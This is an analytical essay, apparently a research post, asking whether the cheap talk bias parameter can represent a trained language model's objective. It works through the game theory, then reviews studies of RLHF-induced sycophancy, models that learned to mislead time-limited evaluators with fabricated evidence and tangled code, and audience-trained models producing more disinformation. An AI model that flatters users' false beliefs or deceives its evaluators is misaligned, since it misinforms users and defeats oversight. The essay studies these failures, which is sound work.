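# Whether a trained model's objective can be treated as a fixed bias parameter

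## The cheap talk model and what a constant bias assumes

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, commits nobody to anything, and can't be verified by an outside party. Most advice is cheap talk. Advisors often want a slightly different decision from the one that would suit the person they advise, and economists use cheap talk theory to work out how much information still gets through. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest form, the model represents the whole conflict with one number, the bias, which is a constant gap between the decision the advisor wants and the decision the listener wants.

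Several recent papers apply the cheap talk model to AI advisors and use its bias parameter to represent the distance between the system's objective and the user's. But a language model gets whatever objective it has from training, which is partly based on people's judgements of its answers, and it is not obvious that one fixed number can describe that objective. Whether it can depends on where the cheap talk model's predictions rely on the bias being constant, so the derivation is worth doing in full.

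### The game

There are two players. The sender (the advisor) observes the state, a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver (the user) reads the message, does not see the state, and chooses an action $a$. Before the message arrives, the receiver regards every value of $s$ as equally likely. Payoffs are

$$U_R=-(a-s)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-s-b)^2,\qquad b>0.$$

The receiver wants the action to match the state $s$, while the sender wants it to be $b$ higher. An example from a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture is an official who advises a central bank and always favours a somewhat different interest rate from the one the bank would choose. Both agree that worse economic news calls for a lower rate, and they differ only on the level. The real economy has many dimensions, but $s$ represents only the one that matters here, the action the receiver would take with full information.

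The talk is cheap because the message appears in neither player's payoff. Neither player can make binding promises. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) uses this lack of commitment to distinguish cheap talk from delegation, where the receiver commits in advance to a rule for responding to messages, and from Bayesian persuasion, where the sender commits in advance to a rule for disclosing the state. In an equilibrium of the cheap talk game, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, meaning that it maximises the player's own payoff given the other's strategy.

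### Why the sender reports only an interval

If the receiver took every report at face value, a sender who saw $s$ would report $s+b$ and get exactly the action it wanted, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If a receiver who knew about the bias subtracted $b$ from each report, the sender would add $2b$. For any fixed correction, the sender's best reply is to add that correction plus $b$, so the two never reach an equilibrium this way.

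In equilibrium, the sender can convey only coarser information about the state. Wolitzky gives the general proof, which is short in the quadratic case. If the sender can bring about two actions $a < a'$ with some message for each, it prefers whichever lies closer to $s+b$. It therefore prefers $a$ in states below some cutoff $s^*$ and $a'$ in states above it, and $s^*+b$ lies exactly halfway between the two actions. A receiver who hears the message leading to $a$ can infer that the state is no higher than $s^*$, so $a$ is no higher than $s^*$ either. The halfway point is then at least $b$ above $a$, which puts $a'$ at least $2b$ above $a$. Only finitely many actions between 0 and 1 can be at least $2b$ apart. The messages thus divide the states into finitely many intervals, and the receiver learns only which interval holds the state. Economists call this a partition equilibrium.

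The lengths of the intervals come from the sender's indifference at each cutoff. Write the cutoffs as $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. The receiver, told that the state lies between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$, picks the midpoint $a_j=(t_{j-1}+t_j)/2$. A sender whose state is exactly $t_j$ must be indifferent between the action below and the action above, so its ideal action lies halfway between them:

$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}=\frac{t_{j-1}+2t_j+t_{j+1}}{4}.$$

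Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before. If two adjacent intervals were equal, their midpoints would average to the cutoff between them, and a sender at the cutoff would strictly prefer the higher action. Lengthening the upper interval by $4b$ raises its midpoint by $2b$ and the average of the two midpoints by $b$, which makes that sender indifferent between the two actions.

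The $N$ lengths have to add up to 1. If the first is $\ell_1$, the sum is $N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)$, so

$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

A partition into $N$ intervals exists only if the first interval has positive length, that is, if $2bN(N-1)<1$. For two intervals, the cutoff is at $\tfrac12-2b$ and the condition becomes $b<\tfrac14$. When $b\ge\tfrac14$, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it and always chooses $\tfrac12$.

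### Two worked cases

When $b=0.04$, four intervals fit, since $2\times0.04\times12=0.96$ is less than 1, but five do not. The first has length $(1-0.96)/4=0.01$, and each later interval is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the other lengths are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The cutoffs are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's four actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. At the cutoff 0.18, the sender's ideal action is 0.22, which is 0.125 from both 0.095 and 0.345, so the sender is indifferent between them. The first interval is so short because 0.04 is close to 1/24, the bias at which a fourth interval stops fitting.

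Within an interval of length $\ell$ the receiver's expected squared error is $\ell^2/12$, and the state falls there with probability $\ell$, so the total expected loss is the sum of $\ell_j^3/12$. For $b=0.04$ this is about 0.0132, compared with 1/12, or about 0.0833, under babbling. The four-interval message therefore removes about 84 per cent of the receiver's expected loss, and reduces the typical error (the square root of the loss) from 0.29 to 0.11. The percentage reduction in loss is one way to measure informativeness.

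With $b=0.12$ only two intervals fit, of length 0.26 and 0.74. The receiver's loss rises to about 0.0352, so the message removes 58 per cent of the babbling loss. With the bias tripled, the advisor can report only "low" or "high", and a "high" report rules out only about the bottom quarter of the scale.

For the equal-prior quadratic game the loss has a closed form,

$$L_R=\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

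The first term is the loss from $N$ equal intervals. The second is the extra loss that arises because the bias makes the intervals unequal. The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus $b^2$. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the equilibrium values for the four positive biases below as a benchmark for language models. The last row follows from the formula.

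| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 and above | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | $0.0833+b^2$ |

These figures describe the most informative equilibrium, but there are others. Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, because a sender whose messages are ignored loses nothing by sending noise, and a receiver who gets only noise is right to ignore it. There is also an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the finest partition, and Wolitzky reports a later supporting argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Their test is whether a sender in the lowest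 state would gain by proving that the state is 0, an admission that seems credible from someone known to lean upwards. With $b=0.04$, this sender's ideal action is 0.04. In the four-interval equilibrium the receiver chooses 0.005, which is closer to the ideal than 0 is, so the sender does not reveal the state. In the three-interval equilibrium the receiver chooses 0.087, which is further from the ideal than 0 is, so the sender would rather reveal the state and the equilibrium fails the test. Babbling fails it by a wide margin.

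### What the model predicts

Six predictions come out of this, and each is something one could look for in an AI advisor.

1. There is no full revelation when $b$ is positive, however small it is.
2. The sender communicates by intervals. Nearby states produce messages with the same effect, and the receiver's action moves in steps.
3. Informativeness falls as $b$ rises.
4. Beyond a threshold (a quarter, in the uniform-quadratic game) there is silence, in the sense that messages no longer carry information.
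5. Intervals widen in the direction of the bias. An advisor who leans upwards is precise about low states and vague about high ones.
6. Before the state is known, both sides would gain from a smaller bias.

The sender does not profit from its bias, because the receiver corrects for it. In any equilibrium, the receiver's average action equals the average state, ½, so the sender never obtains the upward shift it wants. It still loses $b^2$, and it shares the receiver's loss from imprecise communication. At $b=0.12$, the sender's expected loss is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if it could commit to telling the truth.

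The first prediction depends on the sender being able to misreport the state by a small amount. In Wolitzky's example, there are only four possible states (0, ¼, ½ and ¾), so the smallest possible lie is ¼. If the bias is small, a sender in state 0 who claims ¼ gets an action higher than its ideal. For $b$ up to 1/8, the sender gains nothing by lying, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. An advisor who answers yes or no may be honest simply because it cannot lie by a small amount.

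Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, in setting up their comparison, that tests of the third prediction are lopsided. An advisor who conveys less than the maximum may be in one of the less informative equilibria, so vague advice is only weak evidence against the prediction. An advisor who reliably conveys more intervals than the bias allows is stronger evidence against it, because this does not happen in any equilibrium of the game.

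### What "b is a constant" assumes

Crawford and Sobel's general theorem allows the bias to vary with the state. It requires smooth, single-peaked payoffs, a preference on both sides for higher actions in higher states, and a gap between the two ideal actions that never shrinks to zero. Under those conditions, equilibria still take the form of intervals. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs incorrect statements in the original existence proof, and the theorem still holds. The bias is constant in the special case that yields 4 intervals or 2 and a threshold at a quarter. Applied work almost always uses that case, where the single symbol $b$ stands for five separate assumptions.

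The sender's bias is set outside the game, as part of the sender's payoff, and nothing the receiver does can change it. This is a fair description of a lobbyist, because the client's interests were fixed long before the meeting.

The bias is also the same in every state. The recursion adds the same $4b$ at every cutoff only because a sender at 0.18 and a sender at 0.51 both want an extra 0.04. Constancy across contexts is a further assumption, that $b$ does not change with the wording of the question, the subject, or what the receiver has already revealed about their own opinion. The original model does not need to state this assumption because it has only one context.

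The sender and receiver both know the bias $b$. The receiver needs it to translate "high" into an action, because the cutoff is at $\tfrac12-2b$. When a student in the MIT lecture asked whether the bias might be random, the lecturer answered that researchers have studied advisors with unknown leanings, but that here the bias is "commonly known".

The fourth assumption is easy to miss because the model has only two players. A bias is the difference between the sender's ideal action and the receiver's, so it depends on both of them. The same advisor has one bias with a cautious investor and another with a bold one.

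The last assumption is that the sender best-responds. The indifference condition at each cutoff describes a sender that ranks the receiver's possible actions, foresees which action each message leads to, and sends the message that leads to the action it prefers. If the other four assumptions fail, for example because the gap varies or the receiver misjudges it, the gap still exists, but a sender with no stable ranking of outcomes has no ideal action, so $b$ is undefined.

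### How the constant entered work on AI advisors

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the identification most explicitly. The monograph translates game theory into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does. Its table of communication terms pairs "Sender bias $b$" with "Misalignment of the two reward functions". Garrido-Merchán works through $b=0.05$ (three intervals), $b=0.1$ (two) and $b=0.25$ (one), and concludes that the misalignment sets "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". On this account, a wider channel between the two agents would not help, because finer communication is not an equilibrium of their game.

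A researcher who writes both reward functions can define the bias as a fixed parameter. If the sender is trained on $-(a-s-b)^2$ and the receiver on $-(a-s)^2$, then $b$ is the difference between the actions they prefer. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) do something close to this in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. Their sender is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts its messages from experience, and the receiver best-responds to it. The value of $b$, which they call the "preference disagreement", stays fixed while the sender learns.

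Other papers apply the same idea to systems whose objectives are specified less precisely. *Truthful AI Advisors* is motivated by language models that serve as sales assistants, recommenders or negotiators, but its experiments state the bias in the prompt as a number in a payoff formula. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), on AI agents that manage mobile networks, uses the Crawford-Sobel result to put an upper bound on the number of distinct "operational bands" one agent can credibly report to another as their goals diverge. Beyond a threshold of divergence, the capacity is zero.

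Some models outside cheap talk also treat the AI's objective as fixed. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that can commit to a disclosure rule. The state is a string of bits, the user wants to guess each bit correctly, and the AI wants as many guesses as possible to be 1. They prove that, among the disclosure rules that are best for the AI, even the one that is best for the user yields at most 1.5 times what the user would get by guessing from prior knowledge. They take the AI's preference for 1s as given. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops the assumption that the user knows the AI's objective, but keeps the objective fixed. The AI is one of two types, aligned or misaligned, and the person delegating to it cannot tell which.

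These papers prove or measure what follows from an objective that someone has specified. They don't show whether a trained language model has an objective of that form. To find that out, we have to look at how such a model is made.

### How a language model is trained

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains that the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It produces an answer by repeating this step. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, engineers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Once the weights are fixed, they determine a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

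A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an advisor. The classic recipe for getting from one to the other has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces from Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents on human comparisons, to the InstructGPT language models of Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. Engineers first train the model to imitate example answers. Next, evaluators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

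$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

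The third step has a brake. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit errors in the reward model. The usual objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, usually the model after the imitation step, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The policy that solves this problem exactly takes the starting probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the total is 1. Say two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher. With $\beta=0.5$ the better-scoring answer ends up with a probability of 88 per cent, and with $\beta=2$ only 62. So the trained model is a compromise between the score and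 its own earlier habits, and $\beta$ sets the terms.

Today's training goes beyond this recipe. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) notes that the comparisons come from human annotators or from other language models. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the best practices for the penalty are different, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*. But training still uses human judgement. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says the training data includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That description covers the training data as a whole and does not specify how much of the information from users goes into the reward.

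### The objection

No one chooses $b$ in this procedure. A cheap talk sender cares about the receiver's action, whereas the reward model scores text, and the score reflects the truth only to the extent that evaluators could recognise it. If a model trained this way leans in some direction, the lean is a by-product of what people approved of, and those people may include the ones it advises. The lean may depend on the prompt, because the score does. The developer may not know its size, and the user is even less likely to. Because the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, even perfect optimisation would not make the model best-respond to its reward.

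*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on when to delegate decisions to AI, raises two of these points. It notes that classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and calls this assumption "unrealistic for AI systems". It also grants that neural networks may have cyclic or context-dependent preferences, which no utility function can describe. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents that recommend purchases, does not use a utility function. It treats the agent as a measured function from context and prices to recommendations, and defines misalignment as a pattern in which the agent recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, without being asked to. This definition measures the slant of the advice without assuming anything about the agent's objective.

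Herrmann and colleagues nevertheless assume a fully rational agent in their own analysis, and they give a serious defence of doing so. They prove that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is coherent and its reasoning is well understood. They argue that an opaque and incoherent agent can only make the problem harder, so the idealised result is a lower bound on the difficulty.

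The argument probably does not carry over to cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's limit on communication exists because the sender exploits the receiver's trust whenever it can. A sender that does not best-respond might reveal far more than the limit allows, and the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* mostly did, by announcing the state plus the stated bias. Such a sender might also mislead a receiver who does not know which correction to apply, and the idealised model does not bound how much it reveals or how far it misleads.

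A better defence is that the constant was never literally true of human advisors. A consultant's interests also vary from case to case, and economists keep $b$ fixed because it makes the algebra tractable and because the interval structure still holds when the gap varies, provided it never reaches zero. On this view, we should examine which predictions fail when each assumption is relaxed. The objection also has less force for some AI advisors than for others. If a shop instructs its assistant to favour expensive products, the conflict with the customer comes from outside the conversation, much as a lobbyist's does, though it remains uncertain how faithfully the model acts on it. A bias that comes from the training itself has no such outside source.

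## How training on human approval gives an advisor its bias

A bias that comes from training starts with the people who compare responses. If they favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common. The model then tends to endorse the user's stated or implied view whether or not it is right, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives these steps mathematically, and its results show what a bias parameter for such a model would have to depend on.

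### How optimisation amplifies agreement

It is easiest to begin at the end of the chain, with a reward model that already exists. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the exact RLHF solution described earlier is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, the reciprocal of the penalty weight that had the same symbol above, so a larger $\beta$ moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses.

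Suppose a user states a false view. The base policy endorses it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time. The reward model gives an endorsement 1 and a correction 0.5. After optimisation, the probability of an endorsement is

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{\beta}}{0.3\,e^{\beta}+0.7\,e^{\beta/2}}.$$

The probability that the advisor confirms the mistake is 41 per cent at $\beta=1$, about 54 per cent at $\beta=2$, and about 76 per cent at $\beta=4$. As $\beta$ increases, the advisor goes from usually correcting the mistake to usually confirming it, even though its knowledge of the subject stays the same.

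The general result replaces these two reward values with a covariance. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation changes the endorsement rate on a prompt by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Agreement with a false view therefore rises if, and only if, agreement and the exponentiated reward vary together among the responses that the base policy already produces. Writing $p$ for the base policy's endorsement rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsing and correcting responses, the same change equals

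$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

In the example at $\beta=2$, $m_1$ is 7.39, $m_0$ is 2.72 and $Z$ is 4.12, so the change is $0.21\times4.67/4.12$, or 24 percentage points.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so agreement rises if endorsing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The increase is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference.

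The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy which does this whatever the user thinks is effectively immune to the amplification. The immunity is only partial, because optimisation multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $m_1/m_0$ however small those odds are. With the example's rewards, optimisation raises a 1 per cent rate of endorsing the false view to 2.7 per cent at $\beta=2$ and 6.9 per cent at $\beta=4$. The largest changes still occur on questions where the base policy gave mixed answers.

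Under strong optimisation the average reward can be a poor guide, because the exponential gives a few very high scores most of the weight. An appendix to the paper constructs such a case. As an illustration, suppose every endorsement earns 1, while 95 per cent of corrections earn 0 and the exceptionally good 5 per cent earn 5. The average correction then earns only 0.25. At $\beta=0.3$ the endorsement rate rises from 30 to 33 per cent, as the averages suggest. At $\beta=1$ it falls to 12 per cent, because each excellent correction has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148. The same raters and reward model can therefore push an advisor towards the user's view or away from it, depending on how hard the developer optimises.

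The argument also covers best-of-$N$ sampling. Without changing the weights, the developer draws $N$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Here $N$ takes the role of $\beta$. The effect on agreement depends on whether agreement goes with a high rank in the reward model's ordering, and a larger $N$ puts more weight on the very top of that ordering.

### Where the reward gap comes from

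Optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward but cannot create one, so the tilt must come from the raters' comparisons. The reward model represents the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another as the difference between their scores. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response endorses the user's false view and the other corrects it. They prove that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the model's form, the endorsement earns a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds that raters choose it are positive. Their proof also shows that the average reward gap equals these average log-odds. If the preferences do not fit that form, the two still have the same sign as long as the raters' tilt is large compared with the model's error.

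The reward gap of 0.5 in the example therefore corresponds to raters who choose the endorsement 62 per cent of the time. At $\beta=4$, this moderate preference raises the rate at which the model endorses a false view from 30 to 76 per cent.

A reward model can score corrections above agreement on average even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose raters choose nine in ten endorsing responses over a correction 65 per cent of the time, but choose the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous, only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement wins 58.5 per cent of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are $-0.13$, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score. A developer who checked only the win rate would predict the wrong direction of drift under weak optimisation.

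Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they do not share the user's belief. They might also share the belief and reward the response that matches their own opinion. If the second explanation matters, the tilt towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. The conjecture is directly relevant to a thumbs-up button, where the person receiving the advice is always the judge.

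In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. The model predicted 71 per cent of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

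If a rater chooses agreement 56 per cent of the time, six points above chance, the reward gap is 0.24. In the running example, that gap raises endorsement from 30 to 41 per cent at $\beta=2$ and to 53 per cent at $\beta=4$. These figures illustrate the upper end of the effect, because Sharma and colleagues found that raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with the preference for agreement when the prompt contains a false view.

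Rater habits need not be stable either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label data under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that response rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and the reward gap shifts in its favor by about 0.12. At $\beta=4$, that shift multiplies the odds of the validating response by 1.6.

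Collecting more labels would not remove a shift that many raters share, because averaging removes only independent errors. The shift is also harder to measure if raters who work together have correlated judgements. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Its values are illustrative, it has no rater data, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from ranking responses. If the hypothesis is right, an advisor's bias would depend partly on working conditions at a labelling firm and would be largest on prompts about distress.

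### What this does to the bias parameter

The raters' tilt is toward the response that agrees with the user, so it does not favour either side of a question. Shapira and colleagues point out that it can be positive for two prompts that express opposite opinions on the same topic.

To put this in the terms of the cheap talk game, let the true state be $s$ and let the user first mention a belief $u$. Suppose the model reports $u$ when it endorses the belief and $s$ when it corrects it, and let $q$ be the probability of an endorsement. The average slant of its report is then

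$$q\,(u-s).$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\beta=2$, a user who believes 0.7 gets a report 0.11 too high on average, and a user who believes 0.3 gets one 0.11 too low. At $\beta=4$ the slant grows to 0.15 in each direction. A user who is already right gets no slant. If optimists and pessimists are equally common, the average slant over all users is zero, so a researcher who estimated one constant $b$ from the pooled reports would conclude that the advisor was unbiased, although it misinforms each mistaken user more than half the time.

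The slant in the model's messages and $b$, the gap between objectives, have partly different causes here. Rater habits determine the reward gap, which is the nearest thing this model has to an objective. The strength of optimisation determines how far the model's behaviour follows the reward. The user sees only the behaviour, so any $b$ inferred from the advice must depend on the state, the user's stated belief, the raters' habits and $\beta$.

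Two of the assumptions behind a constant bias fail here. The gap varies between states, because it depends on how far the user's belief is from the truth, and between contexts, because it depends on whether the user has revealed a belief. The assumption that the receiver cannot change the bias also looks doubtful, because a user, unlike a legislator facing a lobbyist, can reverse the direction of this advisor's slant by stating the opposite opinion.

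### Evidence from reward models and assistants

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing the language model to support the user in half and to put accuracy first in the other half. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the answer.

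They next applied best-of-$N$ sampling with a different model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the figure of 30 to 40 per cent. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or intensity of sentiment, so the responses may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement. The result also means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. On this evidence, training on approval makes an advisor more honest with some users and less honest with others, and a single constant could not represent both effects.

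Sharma and colleagues made the first broad measurement of this behaviour several years ago, on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that are now long out of date. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and added a sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". Comments on the same text became more positive or more negative to match. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user challenged its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The test with comments is the most relevant to the point about $b$, because changing one sentence of the prompt reversed the slant.

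The same study tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was a hard one because Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

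They found that reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy during the training of Claude 2, while best-of-$N$ sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms of it. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation of example answers probably contribute too.

### A bias that changed within a week

OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and finished releasing the updated version on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

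The training had combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

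Changing the weights of the reward signals can reverse the bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than endorsements, and user ratings score endorsements 0.8 higher than corrections. If user ratings have a weight of 10 per cent, the combined reward is 0.19 higher for corrections. At 40 per cent, it is 0.14 higher for endorsements. The sign changes at a weight of about 27 per cent, even though no rater or user rates differently.

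The episode is not a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It is still good evidence that a developer can unintentionally change an advisor's bias from one week to the next without knowing the new value. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. In the cheap talk model both players know $b$, but here even the company that trained the sender did not. The user trial might have revealed the problem, but it measured the same approval that had helped to cause it.

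### Approval without accuracy

Raters can also reward an answer because it is convincing, whether or not it matches what the user believes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

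After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Wrong outputs became more persuasive. In question answering with a task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models fabricated more plausible evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

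Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they attribute much of the effect to major bugs in the code. In the question-answering task, the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. As a result, the policy often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not check it. When they gave both models the full text in one experiment, reward and accuracy rose together. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team replied that such truncation is common and that hiding the passage simulates raters who have no time to read long articles.

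The critique seems right that the original experiment does not show that standard RLHF misleads people by default. Across the two sets of results, training made answers more persuasive when the judge could not check them and more accurate when the judge could. This suggests that the size of the bias depends on how much raters can verify, which varies by subject.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on audience approval. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A third language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each writing model to imitate the versions that the majority preferred. A variant called text feedback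 also trained the writing model to predict the audience's comments.

Another model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after text-feedback training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
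| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The rates rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The audience was simulated, but El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training worked on human readers, but it does not measure whether they were deceived.

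The exception in the last row shows that the same kind of audience and the same training method can change two models in opposite directions. Disinformation in posts nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by more than a quarter for Llama. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues concerns a different training method, but it suggests that the direction of change depends on what correlates with approval among the responses a model already tends to write. The two models started with different tendencies. If this explanation is right, even a complete description of the audience would not determine the bias of an advisor trained to please it.

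### Can the developer correct the reward?

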